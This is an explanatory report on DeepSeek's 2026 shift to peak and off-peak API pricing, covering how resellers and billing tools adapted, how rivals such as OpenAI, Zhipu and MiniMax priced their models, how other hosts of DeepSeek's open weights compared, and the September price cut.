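By September, Chinese users were calling the peak price "Liang Wenfeng", after DeepSeek's founder, because the last syllable of his name sounds like the Chinese word for "peak". They called the off-peak price "Liang Wengu", replacing that syllable with the word for "valley". The technology site Kuai Keji reported the nicknames in *DeepSeek再次调整价格政策* (roughly, "DeepSeek adjusts its prices again", 2026), when DeepSeek extended the off-peak rate to public holidays. The site advised readers to leave long jobs running over the autumn break and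 check on them by phone.

The OpenRouter figures show no sign that developers moved work to weekends. On the two weekends before the increase, DeepSeek served about four fifths as many tokens a day as on the preceding weekdays. On the first two full weekends after the discount began, it served about half as many. Large weekday jobs in late August and early September lowered the second ratio, but a move to weekends should have raised it. Developers in the Americas had little reason to wait for Saturday, since their working day was already off-peak. The daily totals can't show whether anyone moved work between hours of the same day.

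### Tools and resellers

The same request could now cost two different amounts depending on when it was sent, which made it harder for companies to track their spending on AI. LiteLLM, a program that sends requests to many companies' models and records what they cost, added a setting for off-peak pricing. LiteLLM's *v1.101.0rc1* lists it among the new spending controls, and its *Off-Peak Pricing* uses DeepSeek as the example.

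In LiteLLM, an administrator enters the off-peak hours in UTC, the days on which they apply and the lower prices. The administrator can also set the time zone used to determine the day, which matters for DeepSeek because 23:00 UTC on Friday is already Saturday in China. LiteLLM prices each request by when it finishes, so a request that starts during peak hours and finishes off-peak gets the lower price. If the administrator mistypes the schedule, LiteLLM uses the standard price, which makes the recorded cost too high.

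The setting keeps the accounts accurate but doesn't delay jobs until the price falls. The documented rules cover hours and weekdays but not public holidays, so a company that didn't adjust its schedule for China's autumn holidays would have recorded peak prices that DeepSeek wasn't charging.

Resellers had to decide what to charge their own customers. APIYI considered three options:

- It could copy DeepSeek's two rates. Its billing system could not do this, and customers would have found their costs harder to predict.
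- It could charge the off-peak rate all day. Most of its traffic came during peak hours, so it would have sold its busiest hours at half of what it paid DeepSeek. APIYI argued that a reseller in this position would end up slowing its service or quietly substituting a cheaper source.
- It could charge the peak rate all day.

APIYI chose the peak rate as its fixed price. In a notice to customers on 15 August, *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026), it gave the billing system as a minor reason and backup supply as the main one, because a single price has to cover both DeepSeek's own service and the more expensive suppliers that take APIYI's overflow. It said it took no margin on this.

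That statement can't be true of every request. At night and at weekends, APIYI charged twice DeepSeek's listed price for work that DeepSeek's own service could often handle. It could break even overall only if losses on its backup routes offset that income, and it published no figures to show this. A customer with constant traffic would have paid APIYI $25.08 for the V4-Pro workload, against an average of $15.15 from DeepSeek, although APIYI's bonus credit for topping up reduced the difference. In return, the customer got a fixed price and a service less likely to reject requests at 10 a.m. Beijing time.

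According to InfoQ, dax said that a team working with OpenCode had found a way to match DeepSeek's old prices using rented chips, and that OpenCode was working to offer V4 at a low price outside China through its subscription.

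## How rivals priced their models before and after the increase

A week before DeepSeek warned developers of higher prices, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its smallest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent. Before the cut, agent work cost about fourteen times as much on Luna as on V4-Flash. By 17 August, Luna was cheaper than V4-Flash during Chinese office hours.

### OpenAI's cut of 30 July

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the most capable, Terra is the middle one, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI lowered Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Terra became 20 per cent cheaper, at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, and Sol's price stayed the same.

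OpenAI said it was passing on efficiency gains, some of which came from Sol itself. Sol rewrote the kernels, the low-level code that carries out a model's arithmetic on the chips. Chips can sit idle while data moves around in memory, according to OpenAI engineers quoted by Willison (2026), so Sol looked for work that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. This helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* attributes that gain to speculative decoding, the guess-and-check method that DeepSeek also uses.

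These gains are large enough to explain Terra's new price but not Luna's. If they are independent and apply fully to Luna, the cost of a token falls to about 70 per cent of its old level (0.80 ÷ 1.15), while Luna's price fell to 20 per cent. OpenAI would then cover its costs on Luna only if the old price was at least 3.5 times the old cost. OpenAI also mentioned better routing and context management without giving figures, so its total savings may have been larger. If they were not, it accepted a much smaller margin on Luna.

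Competition is a plausible reason for OpenAI's price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* pointed out that the cut came only three weeks after the models' launch and that cheap Chinese models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Caixin described the cut as an attempt to put pressure on Chinese challengers. OpenAI gave no such motive, and the only rival model in its announcement is Anthropic's Fable 5. The cut can't have been a reaction to DeepSeek's increase, because DeepSeek had not yet announced it.

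DeepSeek's August prices were probably not a response to OpenAI's cut, although Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026) (roughly, "Chinese models join the price competition OpenAI began") presents them as one. DeepSeek had planned peak pricing in June, and a company that feared losing customers to a cheaper rival would be unlikely to triple its prices.

### DeepSeek's new prices beside other models'

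The table uses the agent workload from the previous section, with 90 million cached and 10 million uncached input tokens, and 2 million output tokens. The cached prices of the American models assume a 90 per cent discount, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, describes as usual in the industry. The prices of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, are converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

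| Model | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Cost of the workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4-Flash, before 17 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $2.21 |
| V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $4.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $6.20 |
| V4-Flash, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $8.30 |
| V4-Pro, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $12.54 |
| V4-Pro, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $25.08 |
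| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $29.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $0.15 | $1.50 | $7.50 | $43.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.29 | $1.18 | $4.12 | $46.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $0.20 | $2.00 | $12.00 | $62.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $0.50 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $145.00 |

Uncached input now cost more on V4-Flash than on Luna, even off-peak. V4-Flash's output cost more than Luna's at peak hours and a little over half as much at other times. Only cached input was cheaper on V4-Flash at all hours.

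For this workload, V4-Flash cost a third more than Luna at peak hours and a third less off-peak. A developer with constant traffic all week would have paid $5.01 on average, less than Luna's $6.20. Heavier caching also makes V4-Flash cheaper relative to Luna. If 99 per cent of the input came from the cache, the two would cost almost the same even at peak hours ($4.47 against $4.58).

V4-Pro remained far cheaper than the most capable American models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable model, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Opus 5 still cost nearly six times as much as V4-Pro did at peak hours, and Fable 5's output, at $50, cost more than twelve times as much.

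Google also offered Gemini 3.7 Flash at half price for a limited time, according to Yicai's *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌* (2026) (roughly, "Shares in Hong Kong's two big AI model companies fall"). OpenAI's cut had already made Luna cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison moved a demonstration site from Flash-Lite to Luna the same day.

### Why the price of a token can mislead

A price list shows what a token costs but not how many tokens a model uses. Suppose one model costs $1 per million output tokens and uses 100,000 tokens to solve a problem, while another costs $3 per million and uses 20,000. Solving the problem costs 10 cents with the first model and 6 cents with the second.

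Failures add to the difference. If a developer repeats a task until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then on average:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 10 cents per completed task, while one that costs 8 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs just under 9 cents.

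When V4-Pro came out in April, Artificial Analysis recorded that it generated 190 million output tokens in the firm's Intelligence Index, a set of tests combined into one score. At the launch price of $3.48 per million, that output alone cost about $660, while Zhipu's GLM-5.1 completed the whole index for $544, including input. V4-Flash generated 240 million output tokens, but its price per token was so low that its total was only $113.

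The official V4-Flash, released on 31 July, used 12 per cent fewer output tokens than the April preview and scored 50 on the index, up from 40, while Luna scored 51. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the cost per task as 3 cents for V4-Flash and 5 cents for Luna, a gap of 40 per cent. Artificial Analysis put the gap at about 60 per cent and attributed much of the difference between the models to DeepSeek's 98 per cent discount on cached input.

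Both comparisons use Luna's price after the July cut and V4-Flash's price before the August increase. The table also gives estimates at the new prices. In dollars, V4-Flash's three charges rose to 1.6–2.5 times their old levels off-peak and 3.1–5 times at peak hours, so the cost of a task must have risen by a multiple within those ranges.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | DeepSeek prices used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
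| V4-Flash, official version | 50 | 3 cents | Before 17 August |
| V4-Flash, official version | 50 | 5 to 8 cents (estimate) | Off-peak from 17 August |
| V4-Flash, official version | 50 | 9 to 15 cents (estimate) | Peak from 17 August |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 5 cents | |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | About 20 cents | |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | 50 cents | |

After the increase, V4-Flash was no longer cheaper than Luna at peak hours. Even if it had been 60 per cent cheaper per task before the increase, as Artificial Analysis reported, the smallest possible peak-hour increase would have made it about a quarter more expensive than Luna. Off-peak, the two cost roughly the same. V4-Flash was still much cheaper than Gemini 3.6 Flash at any hour.

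Rai had reported talk of a DeepSeek "death zone", the idea that nobody would buy a model that was weaker than DeepSeek's or cost more. Investment bankers call a similar idea a Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no rival is at least as good for less money, or better for the same money. V4-Flash was on the frontier at the old prices but not at the new peak prices, because Luna scored one point higher and cost less per task.

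Artificial Analysis later tested the official August version of V4-Pro on a newer version of the index with harder tests, so the results can't be compared with the scores and costs in the table. The model scored 23, equal to the median for comparable open-weight models, and cost $1.77 per task at DeepSeek's new peak prices. The same tasks would cost about 89 cents each off-peak. At the prices before 17 August, they would have cost between 15 and 58 cents each, depending on how much of the input came from the cache.

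DeepSeek's own tests were more favorable to V4-Pro. Luo (2026), in *王炸！梁文锋、马斯克同日上新！DeepSeek涨价，中美大模型价差正在收窄* (roughly, "DeepSeek raises prices as the gap between Chinese and American models narrows"), reported that V4-Pro scored 87.9 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 88.0 for Fable 5. Fable 5 led 77.2 to 71.1 on a test of data-science work. If V4-Pro performs this well in customers' work, its peak price is low for its performance. But DeepSeek chose the tests and published the results when it was about to raise the model's price.

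### What Chinese rivals charged

Several Chinese companies had raised their prices long before DeepSeek did. By 6 August, Zhipu had done so three times in 2026 and Tencent Cloud twice, according to Xu. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said its API prices rose by 83 per cent in the first quarter while use grew by 400 per cent, TMTPost's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* reported. Zhipu's models were also improving and demand for coding agents was growing, so its experience is weak evidence of how customers would respond to higher prices alone.

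Zhipu compared its cached price for coding work with that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, not DeepSeek's, and GLM-5.2's prices reflect this. Wallstreetcn's *JPMorgan* (2026), a summary of the bank's research, lists them as 8 yuan for uncached input, 2 yuan for cached input and 28 yuan for output. V4-Pro's new peak prices were close to these for uncached input (9 yuan) and output (27 yuan). But GLM-5.2's cached input cost nearly seven times as much as V4-Pro's at peak hours, which is why the agent workload cost almost twice as much on GLM-5.2.

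MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, also charged more for its new M3 model than for earlier ones, according to TMTPost. JPMorgan judged that M3 faced competition from both stronger models and DeepSeek's cheaper ones.

Moonshot competed mainly on performance. Its Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion for each token, more than twice as many as V4-Pro. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhou (2026) estimated from a hardware test that renting the chips for K3 to process a million input tokens and generate a million output tokens would cost about $17.70. DeepSeek charged $5.28 for the same number of V4-Pro tokens at peak hours, with nothing cached. Moonshot's real costs will differ from an estimate based on retail rental prices, but it could hardly have matched DeepSeek's prices without losing money.

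Moonshot also used K3's licence to protect its prices. It published the model's weights but restricted large cloud companies from selling access to it, Xinhua reported. Alibaba planned to follow Moonshot's example by charging major users of Qwen3.8-Max a share of the revenue they earned with it, according to Asia Tech Review's *DeepSeek enters a new era of raised ambition and higher prices*. DeepSeek's MIT licence has no such terms.

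Xiaomi, by contrast, permanently cut the price of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99 per cent in May. Zhou says Xiaomi and DeepSeek both set prices mainly by adding a profit to their costs. Most other Chinese developers set prices by first deciding which models they want customers to compare theirs with, according to salespeople at these companies.

### What rivals did after 13 August

There is little evidence that any rival changed its prices because of DeepSeek's increase. Moonshot, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance are not known to have linked any price change between 13 August and 10 September to the increase.

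Zhipu had the best opportunity to raise its prices after DeepSeek did. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, the day after DeepSeek published its price list, and initially charged the same as for GLM-5.2. Later that month it launched a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at a tenth of GLM-5.2's price, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). If that ratio applies to all three charges, the agent workload would cost about $4.65 on GLM-5.3-Flash, which is 44 per cent less than on V4-Flash at peak hours and 12 per cent more than on V4-Flash off-peak. At DeepSeek's old prices, the same workload would have cost less than half as much on V4-Flash as on GLM-5.3-Flash.

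DeepSeek's increase therefore much improved GLM-5.3-Flash's market position, but it can't have been the reason Zhipu built the model. Zhipu must have started well before August, because it trained the model on about 30 trillion tokens with a new architecture meant to keep costs low. It could still have set the price just before release. In its results announcement, Zhipu attributed the price to the new design and reported that the cost per token of running its models had fallen by 80 per cent since the start of the year.

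Zhipu first offered the model on OpenCode and OpenRouter as an anonymous test model called Ox-Alpha, which processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. This usage doesn't show how many developers would pay for the model. Zhipu also had limited room for low prices because its gross margin in the first half of the year was 26 per cent, compared with the 82.9 per cent that The Information's sources gave for DeepSeek's API.

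Investors did react to DeepSeek, at least at first. All the changes below are from during the trading day, not closing prices.

| Date | MiniMax | Zhipu | News that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 August | Up as much as 22.8% | | MiniMax joins Stock Connect; DeepSeek's warning |
| 7 August | Up 22.3% | Up 16.3% | First morning after the warning |
| 14 August | Down more than 10% | Down nearly 6% | Day after DeepSeek's price list; GLM-5.3 released |
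| 18 August | Down 12.2% | Down 16.6% | Second day of DeepSeek's new prices |
| 21 August | Up more than 14% | Up more than 10% | New products and services from both companies |

Caixin Global's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026) attributed MiniMax's rise on 6 August to the company joining Stock Connect, which links the Hong Kong and mainland stock markets. The next day, National Business Daily's *大模型双雄，大涨！MINIMAX涨22.34%，智谱涨16.28%* (2026; roughly, "The two big model companies soar") connected both companies' gains to DeepSeek's warning. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek拟大幅涨价抬升行业底线 MiniMax入通次日大涨14%* (2026; roughly, "DeepSeek's planned increase raises the industry's floor") gave both reasons. Zhipu's rise is the better evidence of DeepSeek's influence, because MiniMax joining Stock Connect doesn't explain why investors also bought Zhipu.

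Both shares fell the day after the actual price list came out, even though its increases were larger than many people had expected and should have helped rivals. National Business Daily reported the fall without giving a cause. By midday on 18 August, MiniMax had dropped to HK$293, from HK$363.60 on the morning of 7 August. Yicai blamed the fall on the 18th on several things, including uncertainty about the companies' coming results and disappointment that GLM-5.3 was no larger than GLM-5.2. It also noted that GLM-5.2 still cost more than twice as much as V4-Pro off-peak.

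On 16 August, JPMorgan raised its target price for MiniMax shares from HK$160 to HK$260, mainly because DeepSeek's increase made MiniMax's models cheaper by comparison. It raised its forecasts of MiniMax's revenue for 2027 to 2030 by 11 to 21 per cent but left its 2026 forecast unchanged. It also warned that the benefit came from a competitor's decision and could disappear if DeepSeek changed its prices again, which DeepSeek did less than four weeks later.

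### Whether the price war had ended

Caixin called DeepSeek's increase a break from the long price war among Chinese AI developers. In *DeepSeek built a Claude Code rival, then quadrupled its prices*, Constantin (2026) concluded that DeepSeek had stopped competing on price and was building a product it could charge for. She based this partly on DeepSeek releasing a preview of its own agent software on the same day as the price list.

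Morgan Stanley research cited by Luo gives the claim some support. It found that the average price of Chinese models had risen clearly over the past year, while the prices of closed American models had recently been falling. The bank described Chinese competition as moving from a "price war" to an "intelligence war". However, companies also release larger models at higher prices, which can raise the average even if no one charges more for the same model.

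Chinese companies moved their prices in different directions throughout 2026, which doesn't fit the idea of one price war that ended in August. Zhipu was already raising prices in the first quarter, before DeepSeek and Xiaomi made their large cuts in the spring. On 16 June, Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that analysts expected price cuts in China to continue because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. Less than two weeks later, DeepSeek announced its plan for peak-hour surcharges.

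DeepSeek remained at the low end of the market after the increase. At off-peak hours, V4-Flash's uncached input cost about 40 per cent of the $0.56 that DeepSeek had charged the previous September for V3.1, then its main model. Developers who could wait for off-peak hours still paid less than a year earlier, and for a much better model.

Competition was strongest among small, fast models. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent but left Sol's unchanged, Google discounted a Flash model, and Zhipu kept GLM-5.3 at GLM-5.2's price while selling GLM-5.3-Flash for a tenth of that. DeepSeek had more than tripled peak prices for V4-Flash, its own small, fast model, just as others were lowering theirs. On 12 September, two days after DeepSeek introduced the cheaper V4.1-Flash, TMTPost's *智谱和MiniMax，进入“低价增长”时代* described Zhipu and MiniMax as entering an era of "low-price growth".

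## Other companies that host DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek's customers could also switch to another provider and keep using V4, because its open weights let other companies host it. Switching usually requires a developer to change only an account key, a model name and the web address that receives requests. If DeepSeek charges more than these hosts, it keeps only customers who value something else about its service.

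Liang had told investors that other hosts couldn't match DeepSeek's prices at a sixfold profit but could undercut much higher prices. The old V4-Pro prices support his claim. tokenmonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, a price comparison from before the increase, lists DeepSeek and 14 other sellers. For 150 million uncached input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month, DeepSeek charged $91.35 and the next cheapest seller, Baidu, charged $160. At DeepSeek's August prices, the same usage cost $316.80 at peak hours, and five of the other hosts had been charging less than that. Off-peak, it cost $158.40, slightly less than Baidu's price.

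### What a host needs

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026) lists the official V4-Pro as an 893-gigabyte download. Holding the model therefore takes at least five Nvidia B200 chips, not counting the memory needed for customers' caches. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T* puts the cost of a B200 at $1.95 an hour for a large cloud company. At that rate, eight would cost about $11,400 a month, which even a small company could afford.

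The cost per token depends heavily on how fast each customer receives the answer. A host that promises more speed has to process fewer customers' requests together, so fewer of them share the cost of each pass through the model. SemiAnalysis estimated the hardware cost per million V4-Pro tokens, using prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each:

| Output speed per customer | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
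| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tokens a second | $0.20 | $0.34 |
| 94 tokens a second | $2.34 | $1.63 |
| 138 tokens a second | $5.69 | $4.14 |

At the slowest speed, the hardware costs much less than DeepSeek's old output price of $0.87, but at the fastest it costs more than the new peak price of $3.96. Hosts have chosen different speeds and prices. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026), a guide DeepInfra wrote to promote its own service, cites measurements by Artificial Analysis from November. DeepInfra delivered 65 tokens a second and charged $2.60 for output, with no failed requests. DigitalOcean delivered 140 tokens a second and charged $3.96, but 3.1 per cent of its requests failed.

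Hosts outside China can buy the Nvidia chips that export controls keep from DeepSeek. They also get DeepSeek's speculative decoding for free, because the official V4 files include it. Their main disadvantage is that each has less traffic than DeepSeek, and idle chips raise the cost of every token. Some hosts use this idle capacity by offering discounts on work that can wait. DeepInfra takes 20 per cent off for requests that it may hold for up to ten minutes and then reject. Doubleword, which mainly sells batch processing, charges half price for V4-Pro results delivered within 24 hours. Like DeepSeek's off-peak price, these discounts help fill idle capacity, but the host decides when the work runs.

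A host can also save money by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which uses less memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely. Price lists label four-bit storage "fp4" and eight-bit storage "fp8". DeepSeek itself publishes V4's expert networks, which hold most of the parameters, in four bits, so an fp4 label doesn't prove that a host has degraded the model. Fireworks AI, an American host, runs DeepSeek's mixture of four-bit and eight-bit numbers unchanged.

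Customers who don't want to send their data to DeepSeek may prefer another host regardless of price. DeepInfra and Fireworks AI don't keep the text of requests. OpenRouter can restrict business customers' requests to Europe. One host there, Inceptron, offered the official V4-Flash in November for less than DeepSeek's August off-peak prices for uncached input and output. But the company that sells access to a model isn't always the one that handles the data. Microsoft's *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro* warns that Fireworks AI runs the model and that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems.

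### Why cached input is hard to match

Any host can buy the chips that process new text, but to sell cached input cheaply, it also needs storage that can hold huge numbers of old caches, a network that can load them quickly, and customers who come back before it deletes their caches. DeepSeek designed both V4's compressed cache and its own storage system, and it doesn't charge separately for storage. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives an idea of what storage is worth, listing a price of $0.09 to process a million input tokens and $0.18 to also keep the cache for an hour.

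Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) lists cached input at $0.14, 39 times what DeepSeek charged before August, and uncached input and output at four times DeepSeek's prices. On V4-Flash, Fireworks AI matched DeepSeek's pre-August prices for uncached input and output but charged almost eleven times as much for cached input. Its cached prices were close to DeepSeek's April launch prices, so Fireworks AI had apparently not followed when DeepSeek cut those prices to a tenth a few days after launch.

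DeepSeek gave up much of this lead when it raised V4-Pro's cached price twelvefold. By November, DeepInfra found three hosts charging DeepSeek's peak-hour price of $0.044 and two charging slightly less. None of the seven hosts that Artificial Analysis tracked matched DeepSeek's off-peak price of $0.022.

DeepInfra itself charged $0.10. Compared with DeepSeek at peak hours, its customers saved $1.36 on a million output tokens and $0.02 on a million uncached tokens, but paid $0.056 more for a million cached ones. DeepSeek was therefore cheaper whenever:

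cached input > 24 × output + 0.36 × uncached input

Agents often exceed this. In Artificial Analysis' tests, a task cost $2.98 on DeepInfra and $1.77 on DeepSeek at peak prices, although DeepInfra charged a third less for output tokens.

What customers pay depends on how often a host finds a stored copy of their input, as well as on its listed prices. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists three offers in November with the same prices per million input tokens, $0.13 uncached and $0.028 cached. At one of them, 74 per cent of input came from the cache and customers paid an average of $0.054 per million tokens, while at another the cached share was 45 per cent and the average was $0.085.

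### V4-Pro prices after the increase

Several hosts copied DeepSeek's new peak prices for the official V4-Pro, but most of them had already been charging more than DeepSeek. The last column shows the cost of the agent workload from the earlier sections (90 million cached, 10 million uncached and 2 million output tokens).

| Seller of V4-Pro | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
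| DeepSeek, before 17 August | $0.003625 | $0.435 | $0.87 | $6.42 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.022 | $0.66 | $1.98 | $12.54 |
| DeepSeek, peak | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $25.08 |
| Fireworks AI, April version | $0.14 | $1.74 | $3.48 | $36.96 |
| Fireworks AI, August version | $0.044 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $25.08 |
| GMI, November | $0.035 | $1.056 | $3.168 | $20.05 |
| DeepInfra, November | $0.10 | $1.30 | $2.60 | $27.20 |
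| Doubleword, August version | $0.13 | $1.32 | $3.96 | $32.82 |

Fireworks AI adopted DeepSeek's increased prices, which made the agent workload a third cheaper for Fireworks customers. Fireworks raised only its output price, by 14 per cent. Doubleword made the same changes to its uncached input and output prices, which had been $1.74 and $3.48 for the April version, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. For cached input, Doubleword charged three times DeepSeek's price.

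DeepInfra had also started at $1.74 and $3.48, but it later cut its prices to $1.30 and $2.60. The monthly cost that tokenmonopoly gives for DeepInfra fits only the lower prices, so the cut came before DeepSeek's increase. After the increase, DeepInfra could advertise the lowest output price of the eight sellers without changing its prices again.

No host in the table beat DeepSeek's off-peak price for the agent workload. American developers, whose working day falls in DeepSeek's off-peak hours, had little reason to switch hosts for price alone.

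### V4-Flash prices after the increase

Hosts had more room on V4-Flash, because many of them had been charging about as much as DeepSeek for uncached input and output.

Tencent Cloud sold access both to a version of V4-Flash that it ran itself and to a "Vendor Direct" version, which appears to use DeepSeek's own service. CloudBase, Tencent's app-building platform, applied DeepSeek's new prices to its Vendor Direct models from 17 August, including the unused part of orders that customers had already paid for, according to its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026). Tencent Cloud (2026) told customers on 8 August that billing for the version it ran itself would stay the same, but DeepSeek had not yet published its price list.

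BytePlus, the overseas cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, seems to have raised the price of the July version but not the April version. APIYI's *DeepSeek Peak-Tier Pricing Is Now Live, Plus Two BytePlus-Relayed Legacy Snapshots* (2026) lists APIYI's prices for BytePlus's models on 17 August. The July version's prices matched DeepSeek's peak-hour prices, apart from a tiny difference on cached input. The April version still cost $0.14 for uncached input and $0.28 for output.

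The April version would cost more than the July one only in extreme cases. Even with no uncached input, cached tokens would have to outnumber output tokens by about 75 to one. APIYI warned that the April version would cost more for work with many cache hits, because its cached price was $0.028 instead of $0.014, but the agent workload cost $4.48 on the April version and about $8.30 on the July one. Quality is a better reason to avoid the April version. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* reports that DeepSeek scored it at 7.3 on DeepSWE, a coding test, and the July version at 54.4.

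Other hosts charged well below DeepSeek's new prices for the July version itself:

| Seller of V4-Flash | Cached input | Uncached input | Output | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, before 17 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | $2.21 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $4.15 |
| DeepSeek, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | $8.30 |
| DeepInfra, first price | $0.018 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $2.88 |
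| DeepInfra, later price | $0.015 | $0.06 | $0.18 | $2.31 |
| Doubleword | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.18 | $3.06 |
| SiliconFlow | $0.014 | $0.22 | $0.66 | $4.78 |

DeepInfra and Doubleword charged less for output and uncached input than DeepSeek ever had, which Liang had not expected hosts to do. The whole workload still cost more on either host than it had on DeepSeek before August, because both charged more for cached input. SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists DeepSeek's off-peak prices for output and uncached input, and DeepSeek's peak price for cached input.

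Alibaba Cloud reportedly raised its price much later. In *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices*, Calloway (2026) reported on 20 October that the price of the July version had risen overnight from $0.20 to $0.44 for input and from $0.40 to $1.32 for output. The old prices roughly match Alibaba Cloud's Singapore prices for *deepseek-v4-flash*, which are 1.5 yuan for input and 3 yuan for output, but that price list doesn't include the increase. Calloway took the increase as a sign that subsidized AI was ending. The new prices are identical to DeepSeek's August peak prices, so a simpler explanation is that Alibaba adopted those two months late.

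Other hosts did not follow Alibaba. In November, OpenRouter listed 25 standard offers of the July V4-Flash. Fourteen were at or below DeepSeek's old prices for both uncached input and output, and 21 were below its August off-peak prices. Only two matched the old price of $0.0028 for cached input. One was discounted 80 per cent from DeepSeek's peak prices and the other 90 per cent, and both discounts looked temporary.

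### Why marketplace prices change daily

OpenRouter sends each request to one host, which it chooses by default by weighing price against speed. The price at the top of a model's listing is what one host charges, so it can change when that host changes its price, when a discount ends or when a different host takes its place.

overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) counted 42 changes in 91 days to the listed price of the July V4-Flash. Input ranged from $0.0051 to $0.44. On 26 October the price rose tenfold, from $0.044 to $0.44 for input and from $0.133 to $1.32 for output. Two days later it was down to $0.119 and $0.238. The first pair of prices is what remains of DeepSeek's peak prices after a 90 per cent discount, so the discount had probably lapsed or the listing had moved to a host without one.

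A headline such as overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026) is therefore misleading. The article reports a V4-Pro price for 20 November of $0.22 for input and $9.50 for output, which doesn't match any price on DeepSeek's list.

Some hosts charge very little for input but a lot for output, which makes them look cheaper than they are. On 10 October, Relace charged $0.005 per million input tokens and $1.28 per million output tokens, according to MapleHill Labs' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The agent workload would have cost $3.06 there, more than at DeepInfra. MapleHill's summary line pairs Relace's input price with an output price of $0.18, which Relace did not offer.

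### Whether traffic moved to the hosts

OpenRouter's customers mostly used the cheap offers. In November, under 1 per cent of the July V4-Flash's traffic there went to offers on which customers paid more than $0.60 per million output tokens. The most heavily discounted offer received the largest share, 18 per cent. This is partly because OpenRouter's routing favors low prices even when the customer has not chosen a host.

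Customers paid an average, weighted by each offer's share of traffic, of about $0.24 per million output tokens and $0.042 per million input tokens, cached and uncached together. At DeepSeek's August prices, a customer with constant traffic would have paid about $0.80 for output. If 87 per cent of input came from the cache, as in Vantage's figures for V4-Pro, the average input price would also have been $0.042. The hosts were therefore much cheaper for output, but for input their weaker caching offset their lower prices for uncached tokens.

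These figures can't show how many customers left DeepSeek in August, because DeepSeek had replaced V4-Flash with a newer model in September. The 48 per cent fall in DeepSeek's own OpenRouter traffic in the first week of the new prices is closer in time, and customers could easily have moved that work to cheaper hosts of the same model. There is less sign of a lasting move to other hosts for V4-Pro. Fireworks AI stopped selling the official version by the token on 25 September, six weeks after its release, and told customers to switch to V4.1-Flash.

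## The September 2026 price cut and the end of V4-Pro

DeepSeek's August prices for V4-Flash lasted only 24 and a half days. At noon Beijing time on 10 September, DeepSeek replaced the model with V4.1-Flash and cut all three charges. The new off-peak prices per million tokens were $0.003 for cached input, $0.15 for uncached input and $0.60 for output. Peak prices were still twice as high, and the peak hours stayed the same.

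DeepSeek also planned to withdraw V4-Pro on 14 September and send V4-Pro requests to the new model at the new prices. It dropped the plan on 11 September after users objected, so V4-Pro stayed on sale at its August prices.

### Why V4.1-Flash costs less to run

DeepSeek said in its announcement that the new design let it serve more users at a lower cost and that it was passing on the savings.

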